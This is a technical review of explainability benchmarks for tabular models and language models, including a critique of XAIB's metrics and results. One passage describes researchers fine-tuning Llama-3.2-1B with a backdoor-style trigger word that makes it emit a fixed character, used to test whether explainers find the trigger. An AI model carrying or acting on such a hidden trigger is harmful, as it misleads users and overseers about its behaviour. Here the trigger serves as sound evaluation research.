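| | Gradient-boosted trees | Neural network with open weights | Language model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Yes | Yes | With log-probabilities, or a measure of text similarity |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Yes | No |
| Attention, LRP | No | Yes, if the architecture fits | No |
| Influence estimates by retraining | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | No |
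| Test: remove parts of the input | Yes | Yes | With log-probabilities, or a measure of text similarity |
| Test: randomise the weights | Only with a substitute, such as training on shuffled labels | Yes | No |
| Test: remove and retrain | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | No |

Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, which compare inputs with thresholds. The rejection score may jump when debts pass 18,000 and stay flat on either side, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Tree SHAP uses the trees' branches instead of gradients, so it needs access to the model's internals.

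### The models that benchmarks supply

For *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on each of eight tabular datasets. The published scores cover these 16 small models, none of which is tree-based. Sources disagree on whether users can add their own models. M4 requires neural networks that work with PaddlePaddle, so a bank with a PyTorch network would have to convert it first.

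XAIB ships with only three small scikit-learn classifiers: a support vector machine, a neural network and k-nearest neighbours. Scikit-learn has no built-in way to compute the gradient of these models' outputs with respect to their inputs, so Integrated Gradients would need extra code, while LIME and SHAP work without it.

Because OpenXAI supplies the model, it can use the coefficients of a logistic regression as the ground truth. The table shows results for HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked features that match the ground truth, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the same positions. The prediction gap is the average change in the model's output when the test adds a little noise to the features that the explainer ranks highest.

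| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Prediction gap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 |

The gradient's perfect scores follow from the choice of ground truth. For a logistic regression with coefficients $w_i$,

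$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sigma'(\cdot)\, w_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns the weighted sum into a probability. The factor $\sigma'(\cdot)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient simply returns the coefficients on a different scale. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference, as in the house-price example, so a feature can have the largest coefficient and still get a score of zero. That is a reasonable answer for this applicant, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

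The prediction gap also favours gradients because it adds noise, as Picard and colleagues found for deletion tests. OpenXAI can apply only this one of the three metrics to its neural networks, because they have no coefficients to compare explanations with. For the network trained on diabetes data, the gradient and LIME both scored 0.074, SHAP scored 0.056 and random explanations scored 0.034.

### Why SHAP and LIME changed places

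The reversal between SHAP and LIME in *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* covers only two of the four possible combinations of model and dataset:

| | Breast-cancer data | Noisy synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | SHAP better on almost all metrics | Not shown |
| Neural network | Not shown | LIME better on most metrics |

The model and the dataset changed together, so either could have caused the reversal. The noisy dataset has 14 features, of which five are redundant and two are copies of others. An explainer can divide importance among such features in several defensible ways, which might affect SHAP and LIME differently. The network might also respond to its inputs less smoothly than the support vector machine does. If LIME also beat SHAP for the support vector machine on the synthetic data, the dataset alone could explain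 the reversal. Moiseev and colleagues write that they ran every compatible combination, so the missing results should exist.

The evidence is also thin because the synthetic dataset has only 100 rows, and XAIB sets aside a fifth of them for evaluation, which leaves 20 test cases.

OpenXAI provides a cleaner comparison because it trains both of its models on the same data. The next table shows relative input stability on data from the Framingham Heart Study. This metric measures the largest change in an explanation relative to a tiny change in the input. The scores are logarithms, and lower is better.

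| Explainer | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 4.11 |
| Gradient | 1.25 | 5.06 |
| LIME | 8.95 | 26.56 |
| SHAP | 9.64 | 16.77 |
| Random | 11.76 | 11.76 |

LIME is slightly more stable than SHAP for the logistic regression but much less stable for the network. Only the model changed, so changing the model can be enough to reverse the ranking of the two explainers, at least on this metric. Both explainers are also more stable than random scores for the logistic regression but less stable than random scores for the network.

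The size of the effect is uncertain because the metric divides by the size of the explanation, so a few near-zero explanations could dominate the average. On the diabetes data, LIME remained more stable than random scores for the network too (10.83 against 11.86). LATEC found that rankings mostly carry over between architectures, which is compatible with such reversals because its rankings average over many metrics and datasets.

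### XAI-Units: networks with weights set by hand

Even with a simple model, somebody has to decide what counts as a correct explanation. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network performs one known kind of reasoning, and they pair each network with matching synthetic data. In most cases, they use the change in output when an input is set to zero as the ground truth.

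In the conflict test, one input can cancel another's effect. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model in which a normal temperature usually counts as a good sign, but doesn't count if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the temperature adds 6 points to a health score and the drug reduces that contribution to 0. To compute the ground truth, the test first removes the drug, which raises the output from 0 to 6, so the drug gets −6. It then removes the temperature, which lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the temperature gets 6.

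In the interaction test, one input changes the weight of another. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 for younger applicants and 3 for older ones. An older applicant with a salary of 2 then scores 6 points. This time, the ground-truth calculation removes the salary first, so salary gets all 6 points. With the salary removed, changing the age group makes no difference, so age gets 0.

| Test | Ground truth | Gradient × input | Exact Shapley values |
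|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: temperature, drug | 6, −6 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Interaction: salary, age | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 2 |

Shapley values average over both orders of removal, so even an exact calculation disagrees with the ground truth in both tests. The order also determines how well gradients do. A conflict is an interaction in which the second weight is zero. If the conflict test removed the temperature first, as the interaction test does with the salary, both inputs would get 0 and gradients would match the ground truth exactly. The correct explanation therefore depends on a convention about the order of removal, even though the weights are known exactly.

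Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table shows the mean squared error of each explainer, averaged over five runs of 1,000 test cases.

| Explainer | Conflict, hand-set | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-set | Interaction, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
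| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Integrated Gradients was perfect on the hand-set interaction network but slightly worse than Shapley sampling on the trained one. In the conflict test, it did better on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so the gradient is less likely to vanish. Another possible reason is that Integrated Gradients also evaluates the network at drug-input values between 0 and 1. If those values never occur in the data, training does little to determine the network's output there.

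These differences illustrate how hand-set networks are less realistic, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on them may not carry over to real networks. But the trained networks are imperfect too, so some of the error measured on them may come from the network rather than the explainer.

Tests with a known answer are especially useful for finding software errors. In another test, some inputs raise the scores of all classes equally and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should give these inputs no importance, but the version in the widely used library Captum had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied to the wrong kind of output. Correcting this step reduced the error to zero.

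The image tests in XAI-Units use only trained networks, which makes their results harder to interpret. When the background contained no information about the class, explainers placed about 95% of the importance on the foreground shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer's explanations may be worse, or the transformer may actually use the background. The reference marks only the shape, so the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

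### Language models

XAI-Units also has a test for language models. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". A good explanation of that answer should identify the trigger word. They made two versions, one trained more aggressively to respond to the trigger.

| Explainer | Importance on the trigger, milder version | Importance on the trigger, aggressive version |
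|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The ranking was the same for both versions, with feature ablation, which removes one token at a time, in first place. But the explainers gave clear results only for the aggressive version, which solved just 8.0% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 49.8% for the original Llama.

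*ICE* tests attention and gradient explanations on seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using four English datasets. It keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes the rest and measures how much of the original prediction remains:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. If the full text scores 0.78, the kept tokens 0.72 and an empty text 0.50, retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The test then repeats this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. An explanation that beats 46 of them has a win rate of 92%.

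With deletion as the removal rule, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer had win rates below 50%, meaning they did worse than random tokens. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient explanations. A few win rates, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, were so close to 50% that they are better described as no different from random.

Results also varied widely within a single model. For Llama 3.1, gradient explanations won 97.2% of comparisons on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 42.2% on classifying news by topic. Qwen 2.5 was the only model that stayed above 50% on all four datasets with both explainers.

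The removal rule could overturn a result here too. For attention explanations of Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, the win rate was 86.4% when *ICE* deleted tokens but 42.6% when it replaced them with tokens from other texts. For Qwen, the two rules gave almost the same win rate, 77.3% and 77.5%.

*ICE* also covers ten models accessed through interfaces, including Grok 4 and Gemini 3, but for these it tests written reasoning steps instead of importance scores for tokens. In 44% of cases, its result on comprehensiveness differed from that of an older method that makes no random comparisons. In most of these cases, the older method gave a good score because removing any steps, even randomly chosen ones, disrupted the answer.

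*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares more explainers but uses fewer models. Its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets, and a further test uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The paper's own explainer, Grad-ELLM, scored highest on comprehensiveness, but for one of the main models its average was only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores. Most explainers beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the information.

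Papers that introduce an explainer tend to report stronger results for it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that, on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, its method won all 40 comparisons with a simpler way of combining the same importance scores. Such results are weaker evidence than those from an independent benchmark, because the inventors of a method also choose its tests.

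If a model is available only through an interface, an open model might stand in for it when generating explanations. Chlenski and colleagues tested this on 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in log-odds. They measured agreement between models as the squared correlation, where 1 is perfect.

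The median agreement between open and closed models was 0.669 on predictions but only 0.404 on the importance of sentences. Some of the agreement on predictions occurs because both models answer correctly. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the medians across all pairs of models were much closer, at 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for importance. When the test removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on importance across all pairs fell to 0.168.

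Attention patterns were very similar across open models, with a median agreement of 0.904, but had almost no relationship with the effect of removing a sentence (0.002). Researchers with full access to open models may therefore learn little from attention patterns about which sentences affect a closed model's answer, even when those patterns agree across the open models.

Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a substitute to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other questions, it was right 47% of the time.

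## Feature importance and selected examples: how the tests differ

In the loan example, one explainer scored debts, income and years in the job, and another returned past applicants. The scores form a vector with one entry per field, so a test can replace the value in the highest-scoring field and see how the model's output changes. A returned applicant is a pointer to a record in the bank's files and doesn't identify any part of the current application, so the test has nothing to replace.

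A benchmark can also measure how far apart two feature importance vectors are by subtracting one from the other. With selected examples, it can only check whether two record numbers match, because record 17 is no closer to record 18 than to record 400. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that examples cannot be evaluated in the same way as feature importance. XAIB evaluates the same properties for both types but uses different metrics.

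### XAIB's metrics, property by property

Most of the metrics compare explanations before and after some change. For importance scores, XAIB's *metrics.feature importance* page uses the root mean squared error, averaged over the test inputs:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(a_{ij}-a'_{ij}\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $d$ is the number of features, and $a_{ij}$ and $a'_{ij}$ are the scores of feature $j$ for input $i$ before and after the change. For selected examples, XAIB counts how often the explainer returns the same record:

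$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[k_i = k'_i\right]$$

where $k_i$ and $k'_i$ are the records selected before and after the change, and the bracket counts as 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

| Property | Importance scores | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | $D$ after replacing the model with a random one | $S$ after replacing the model with a random one |
| Continuity | $D$ after adding a little noise to the inputs | $S$ after adding a little noise to the inputs |
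| Contrastivity | Label difference: distance between explanations for different classes | Target discriminativeness: F1 score of a new model trained on the examples |
| Coherence | Average distance from other explainers' scores | Same-class check: share of examples in the same class as the input |
| Compactness | Sparsity, measured by the Gini index | None |
| Covariate complexity | Entropy of the scores | Entropy of the example's feature values |

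The correctness test is the model randomisation check from the previous section. XAIB replaces the trained model with a different one that acts as a random baseline, instead of scrambling the trained model's weights.

Correctness and continuity tests carry over fairly directly between feature importance and selected examples, but contrastivity tests don't. Label difference, the contrastivity test for feature importance, compares the explanations for "reject" and "approve" on a single application. A nearest-neighbour explainer returns the same past applicant for both classes, so XAIB instead tests the selected examples as a whole set, by training a new model on them and measuring how well that model separates the classes.

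Label difference, like the random logit test in Quantus, is not very informative when there are only two classes, because SHAP's scores for approval are then its scores for rejection with the signs reversed.

Coherence is agreement with background knowledge, and both metrics measure it only indirectly. The feature importance metric uses the other explainers as a proxy for common sense, and the metric for selected examples is based on the assumption that a sensible example belongs to the same class as the input.

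Compactness has no metric for examples. The number of features is fixed, so XAIB measures how unequally the explainer distributes importance among them. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the standard Gini index is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(2j-d-1)\,a_{(j)}}{d\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_{(j)}}$$

It is 0 if all features get the same score and close to 1 if only one of many features has a nonzero score. The number of examples returned, an obvious counterpart for selected examples, could not distinguish explainers that all return one.

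Covariate complexity is about how easy an explanation's features are to understand. The metric, $-\sum_j a_j \log a_j$, makes some sense for importance scores, because it is low when a few features dominate. When the explanation is an example, the metric is calculated from the past applicant's own figures. With both fields scaled from 0 to 1, an applicant at 0.4 on debts and 0.4 on income gets 0.73, and one at 0 on debts and 1 on income gets 0. It is hard to see why a loan officer would find the first applicant harder to understand.

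### Correctness by hand on four applicants

Suppose a benchmark explains the rejection scores of four applicants twice, once with the bank's model and once with a random model. One explainer scores debts and income, and the other selects a past applicant. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Applicant | Scores, bank's model | Scores, random model | Distance | Record, bank's model | Record, random model | Same record? |
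|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 17 | 42 | No |
| 2 | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | 0.8 | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.0 | 23 | 5 | No |
| 4 | (1, 0.4) | (0.4, 1) | 0.6 | 31 | 31 | Yes |

For applicant 2, both scores change by 0.8, so the distance is $\sqrt{(0.64+0.64)/2} = 0.8$. The average distance is 2.4/4 = 0.60, and the share of unchanged examples is 2/4 = 0.50.

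The explanations should change when the model changes, so a larger distance is better, but a larger share of unchanged examples is worse. An explainer whose output didn't depend on the model at all would get 0 for its scores and 1 for its examples, the worst possible result on both measures.

The count of unchanged examples is also coarse. If records 17 and 42 describe almost identical people, applicant 1's explanation has barely changed, but the metric counts a complete change. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) avoids this. It has the explainer rank all the training records under each model, then computes the correlation between the two rankings.

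### Six small datasets and two results tables

The experiment in *Open and Extensible Benchmark for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* uses four datasets that come with scikit-learn (breast cancer, digits, wine and iris), the noisy synthetic dataset from the previous section, and a plain synthetic one of the same size. In the plain one, all 14 features matter and each class forms one cluster.

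SHAP and LIME explain a support vector machine and a neural network. The example explainer is k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which finds the training records closest to the input. One version uses straight-line distance (l2), and the other uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors. Both versions explain a KNN classifier. The models, SHAP and LIME run with their default settings.

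Each type also has two baselines. For feature importance, the constant explainer gives every feature a score of 1, and the random one draws scores between −25 and −5, an odd range chosen to test the rescaling of scores. For examples, the constant explainer always returns the first record in the dataset, and the random one returns a random record. Moiseev and colleagues include the baselines partly to check the metrics. They argue that a useful metric should score a real explainer differently from one that certainly lacks the property being measured.

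The next table gives the feature importance results, averaged over datasets and models. The first row shows whether higher or lower scores are better, according to the article.

| Explainer | Correctness | Continuity | Contrastivity | Coherence | Compactness | Covariate complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marked as better* | *Higher* | *Lower* | *Higher* | *Lower* | *Higher* | *Higher* |
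| Constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 0.31 | 56.38 |
| SHAP | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.11 | 71.06 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.28 | 0.16 | 69.51 |

These are the results for selected examples:

| Explainer | Correctness | Continuity | Contrastivity | Coherence | Covariate complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Marked as better* | *Higher* | *Lower* | *Higher* | *Lower* | *Higher* |
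| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 12.98 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 16.38 |
| KNN (l2) | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 16.80 |
| KNN (cosine) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 16.84 |

Some of the importance numbers don't fit the documented formulas. XAIB rescales each batch of importance scores to between 0 and 1, so a root mean squared error cannot exceed 1, yet the random explainer gets about 1.8. The code probably adds up the squared differences without dividing by the number of features, $d$. For two vectors of random numbers, the result would be about $\sqrt{d/6}$, which averages 1.81 over the six datasets. A true root mean squared error would be about 0.41 on every dataset.

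This changes how much each dataset affects the averages. The random explainer's expected distance is about 3.3 on digits, which has 64 features, and 0.8 on iris, which has four, so digits has much more influence than iris.

The entropy values are also too high. If 64 scores add up to 1, their entropy is at most 6 bits, but the random explainer's value is 56.38. This is close to what the formula gives when the scores are not normalised and the results are summed over ten explanations, and ten is the batch size in the sample code on XAIB's *xai-benchmark* page. If the value was computed this way, it depends on the batch size, which has nothing to do with the explanations.

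### Four reversed directions in the example results

By the article's markings, the constant example explainer gets a perfect score for correctness and the worst score for continuity. But this explainer always returns the same record, so it ignores the model and its explanation never changes. Both markings must be wrong if the numbers follow the documented definitions.

If the correctness metric counted changed examples, the constant baseline explainer would score 0 and the random one about 1, but the table shows the opposite. The metric is therefore the share of unchanged examples, and lower is better. The direction is correct in XAIB's documentation, so the mistake is in the article.

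The documentation for continuity contains the mistake too. It describes an explainer as continuous if it returns the same examples for slightly changed inputs, but then says that lower scores are better and lists the constant explainer as the worst case and the random one as the best. This direction may have come from the feature importance version, which measures distance and correctly treats the constant explainer as the best case.

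Higher scores appear to be better on the same-class check, although the article marks lower as better and the documentation doesn't specify a direction. With balanced classes, a random record should match the input's class half the time on the three two-class datasets, a third of the time on wine and iris, and a tenth of the time on digits, for an average of 0.38. The random explainer scored 0.37, so the metric evidently counts matches.

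| Metric for examples | Article | Documentation | Direction that fits the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model randomisation | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Small noise | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Target discriminativeness | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Same-class check | Lower | Not given | Higher |
| Entropy | Higher | Lower | Lower |

Only target discriminativeness has the right direction in the article. In the importance table, only entropy is reversed. The article's discussion supports the documentation on entropy, since it describes LIME as the simpler method and LIME has the lower entropy. By the printed directions, SHAP beats LIME on four of the six metrics, but correcting entropy's direction makes it three each.

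Correcting the direction doesn't fix the entropy metric. According to the documentation, the worst case is a constant explainer, which gives every feature the same score. Yet the constant explainer's 0.00 is now the best result in the table, because rescaling turns all its scores into 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The documentation is also inconsistent about the baselines. According to XAIB's *Feature importance explainers* page, the constant explainer should maximise the model randomisation check, but the metric's definition lists this explainer as the worst case. In the results, the constant explainer scores 0.00, the minimum.

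### Why random scores beat SHAP and LIME

Moiseev and colleagues first interpret the random explainer's lead in correctness to mean that SHAP and LIME are less sensitive to the model than they may seem. They then add that the result is expected, because random explanations have a large advantage when the comparison involves a random model. XAIB's documentation also states that explanations that change more are not necessarily more correct.

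The reply explains the random explainer's score, but it also undermines the conclusion about SHAP and LIME. The random explainer's output changes just as much when the model stays the same, so its lead over SHAP and LIME is no evidence that those two are insensitive to the model.

The problem also occurs outside XAIB. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied randomisation checks that use SSIM, an image similarity measure. They proved that, under mild conditions, uncorrelated heatmaps minimise the expected similarity. Pure noise therefore passes easily, and the check cannot distinguish sensitivity to the model from noise in the explanation.

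Binder and colleagues also found that this affects the ranking of real explainers. Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the gradient method) and several versions of LRP did worse than noisier gradient methods on the randomisation check, but substantially better on a test that blurred parts of the image and recorded the model's output. They conclude that the check should not be used to rank explainers. Nauta and colleagues similarly treat sensitivity to the model as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

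Binder and colleagues point out that randomising only the upper layers of a network leaves the lower layers intact, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. This criticism doesn't apply to XAIB, which replaces the whole model, but their objection about noise still does.

XAIB's own results can be used for a rough correction. The noise check measures how much an explanation changes when the model stays the same and the input barely changes. Subtracting that from the change under a random model shows how much of the change is due to the model. For selected examples, the table below uses the share that changed, which is one minus the published score.

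| Explainer | Change with a random model | Change with slightly altered inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance: random | 1.78 | 1.79 | −0.01 |
| Importance: SHAP | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Importance: LIME | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Examples: constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Examples: random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Examples: KNN (l2) | 0.02 | 0.38 | −0.36 |
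| Examples: KNN (cosine) | 0.00 | 0.37 | −0.37 |

After this correction, all four baselines are at about zero, as they should be. SHAP and LIME clearly react to the model, and SHAP moves ahead of LIME. The KNN explainers react much more to slightly altered inputs than to a completely different model. The correction is only rough, because the result depends on how much noise the test adds. Running the explainer twice on the same input and model would measure its randomness more cleanly.

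The random explainer also beats SHAP and LIME on contrastivity for the same reason, since its two explanations differ whether or not the classes do. Its lead on sparsity is more surprising and may come from the rescaling. Suppose an explainer gives debts a score of 0.3, income −0.2 and eight irrelevant fields 0. Ignoring the signs, the Gini index is 0.82, which is very sparse. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 turns debts into 1, every irrelevant field into 0.4 and income into 0, so income now has the lowest score even though it mattered. The index falls to 0.21, below the roughly 0.3 that random numbers get.

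With the direction for entropy corrected, at least one baseline beats both SHAP and LIME on five of the six importance metrics. The exception is coherence, but that metric probably includes the baselines among the explainers that define common sense. If it compared only SHAP and LIME, their scores would be about equal, because the distance between them is the same in both directions, but the scores are 1.16 and 1.28.

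The constant and random baselines are worth keeping even when they score best, because without their rows nobody could have found the reversed directions from the article's tables. Random selection can also be a strong baseline for example-based explainers. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) reports that common strategies for selecting training documents often do worse than random baselines.

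### Nearest neighbours explaining a nearest-neighbour model

Moiseev and colleagues conclude that the KNN explainers do best on almost all metrics. With the metrics' directions corrected, the KNN explainers beat both baselines on only two of the five metrics, target discriminativeness and the same-class check.

Those two metrics probably measure nearly the same thing. Random selection got an F1 score of only 0.28. It should have done reasonably well if the new model had learned from each selected record with that record's own label, because the records would then form an ordinary training set. XAIB probably instead pairs each example with the true label of the input it explains, so a randomly selected example often has the wrong label. In that case, the new model can succeed only if examples tend to belong to the same class as the inputs they explain, which is what the same-class check counts.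 The two metrics also give similar scores, 0.63 and 0.65, for both versions of KNN.

Moiseev and colleagues interpret the result as showing that examples selected by KNN train a better model than random ones, and they suggest further experiments. If the random examples have mismatched labels, the comparison provides little evidence about which records are useful for training.

KNN does almost as badly as possible on correctness, because at least 98% of its examples stay the same when a random model replaces the trained one. This is as expected, since KNN compares raw inputs without using the model. Hanawa and colleagues likewise found that, with neural networks, explainers that compared raw inputs by straight-line distance or cosine similarity failed the randomisation test. The same measures passed when applied to activations in the network's last hidden layer. They also returned an example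 of the predicted class more often, 88% and 89% of the time, compared with 62% and 67% for raw inputs.

XAIB's choice of model makes its result harder to interpret. A KNN classifier predicts by a vote among the nearest training records, so the nearest record helps determine the prediction. The l2 explainer is therefore faithful by construction for this model, but it fails the randomisation check because it would return the same record for any other model. If the bank used a neural network, the nearest past applicant might have had no special influence on the decision.

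### What supporting two explanation types involved

XAIB handles both types of explanation in one workflow. They share datasets and an explainer interface, and only the metrics and evaluation scripts differ. This is an advance on benchmarks whose code requires each explanation to be a vector of scores.

The same property name can refer to different measurements for feature importance and selected examples. For correctness, LIME scores 0.99 and KNN with straight-line distance scores 0.98, but LIME's score is a distance between changed explanations, while KNN's is the share that didn't change. Contrastivity and coherence also measure different things for the two types, and compactness applies only to importance scores.

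The experiment also doesn't test the main use of example selection, which is explaining a model whose reasoning people can't follow. XAIB already includes a support vector machine and a neural network, so running the example explainers on them should take little new code. The KNN explainers' correctness scores would probably stay near 1.00, since these explainers ignore the model and return the same records for each one. A more useful test would add an explainer that uses the network's hidden layer and keep the raw-input version as a baseline.

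## Benchmarks for counterfactuals, prototypes, training-data influence and concepts

XAIB, OpenXAI, M4, LATEC and BEExAI have no tests for counterfactuals or for explanations that identify which training records influenced a model. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for these two explanation types, and others for prototypes and for the concepts a network represents internally.

### Two counterfactuals for one applicant

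The loan applicant earns 30,000, owes 18,000 and has a rejection score of 0.65, and the bank rejects anyone above 0.5. Suppose counterfactual A raises the income to 40,000, and counterfactual B raises it to 33,000 and cuts the debt to 13,000.

Most evaluations use some version of four metrics. Let $x$ be the original application, $x'$ the counterfactual and $d$ the number of fields.

- Validity is whether the model gives $x'$ the desired output. Benchmarks report the share of counterfactuals that succeed.
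- Sparsity is the number of changed fields, $\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$, or that number divided by $d$. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Proximity is the distance between the two, $\lVert x-x'\rVert_p = \big(\sum_{j}|x_j-x'_j|^p\big)^{1/p}$, with all fields on a common scale. Lower is better here too.
- Plausibility is how much $x'$ resembles real data. One version is the average distance to the $k$ nearest training records, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x'-x_{(i)}\rVert_p$. Another is $\log \hat{p}(x')$, where $\hat{p}$ is a model's estimate of how common such records are.

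Suppose incomes in the bank's records span 80,000 and debts span 50,000, so that A's change in income counts as 10,000/80,000 = 0.125. (These figures and the last row of the table are invented.)

| | A: income 40,000 | B: income 33,000, debts 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New rejection score | 0.48 (valid) | 0.49 (valid) |
| Fields changed | 1 | 2 |
| Distance with $p=1$ | 0.125 | 0.138 |
| Distance with $p=2$ | 0.125 | 0.107 |
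| Average distance to the two nearest past applicants | 0.075 | 0.035 |

A changes fewer fields, and B looks more like a real applicant. The value of $p$ determines which one is closer to the original, because squaring makes several small changes count for less than one large change. The two studies described next use different values of $p$ for numerical fields, so they would rank A and B differently.

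### CEL: 14 methods on tabular data

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a library and benchmark with 14 counterfactual methods and 18 tabular datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. The models are logistic or linear regression and a standard neural network. Ten of the methods explain one case at a time, and the other four look for changes that work for a whole dataset or for subgroups. For datasets with more than two classes, the benchmark tests only one pair of classes.

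No method won on every metric. The table shows the main results for methods that explain one case at a time.

| Method | Did well on | Did less well on |
|---|---|---|
| PPCEF, CCHVAE | Validity, plausibility | Proximity, where CADEX was better |
| CADEX | Proximity | Plausibility, and validity on data with categories |
| DiCE | Sparsity | Plausibility |
| CEGP | Sparsity | Speed (474 seconds on average, against 12 for CCHVAE) |
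| SACE | Staying near real data | Proximity |

PPCEF may have had an advantage on plausibility. It generates counterfactuals using a normalising flow, a type of neural network that estimates how common a record is, and CEL also uses a normalising flow to score plausibility. Two of CEL's four authors also co-wrote the PPCEF paper. But CCHVAE uses a different kind of network and also scored well, so the shared technique probably doesn't explain the whole result.

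For regression, Furman and colleagues conclude that a 2017 method by Wachter and colleagues dominates, but they compared it with only one other method, CEARM. The task was to raise the prediction by 20% of the target's range, or 0.2, since the targets run from 0 to 1. Both methods missed the requested value by about 0.1 on average, so they removed only about half the error that would result from returning the original input unchanged.

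Distances can also mislead when a method often fails. AReS, which searches for rules that apply to the whole dataset, found valid counterfactuals for only 17% of cases in a census dataset. Furman and colleagues report that its counterfactuals are closer "when successful", but the people for whom it succeeded may already have been near the threshold. A fair comparison would measure every method's distances on the same people.

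### No single measure beyond validity

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that no clear guidelines exist for judging counterfactuals by any single measure except validity. Many methods optimise particular criteria, and the papers introducing them tend to report better results on selected criteria. Some of those criteria conflict, and very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals for the same case.

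Stefanowski contrasts this with other explanations, for which researchers can use fidelity (how well an explanation reproduces the model's predictions). The contrast seems overstated, since faithfulness metrics also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. There is still a real difference, because A and B are both true statements about the bank's model, and the remaining metrics only help to decide which would be more useful.

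Stefanowski describes a proposal to collect counterfactuals from several methods and discard any that another counterfactual matches or beats on every criterion. If too many remain, the procedure picks the one closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value on each criterion.

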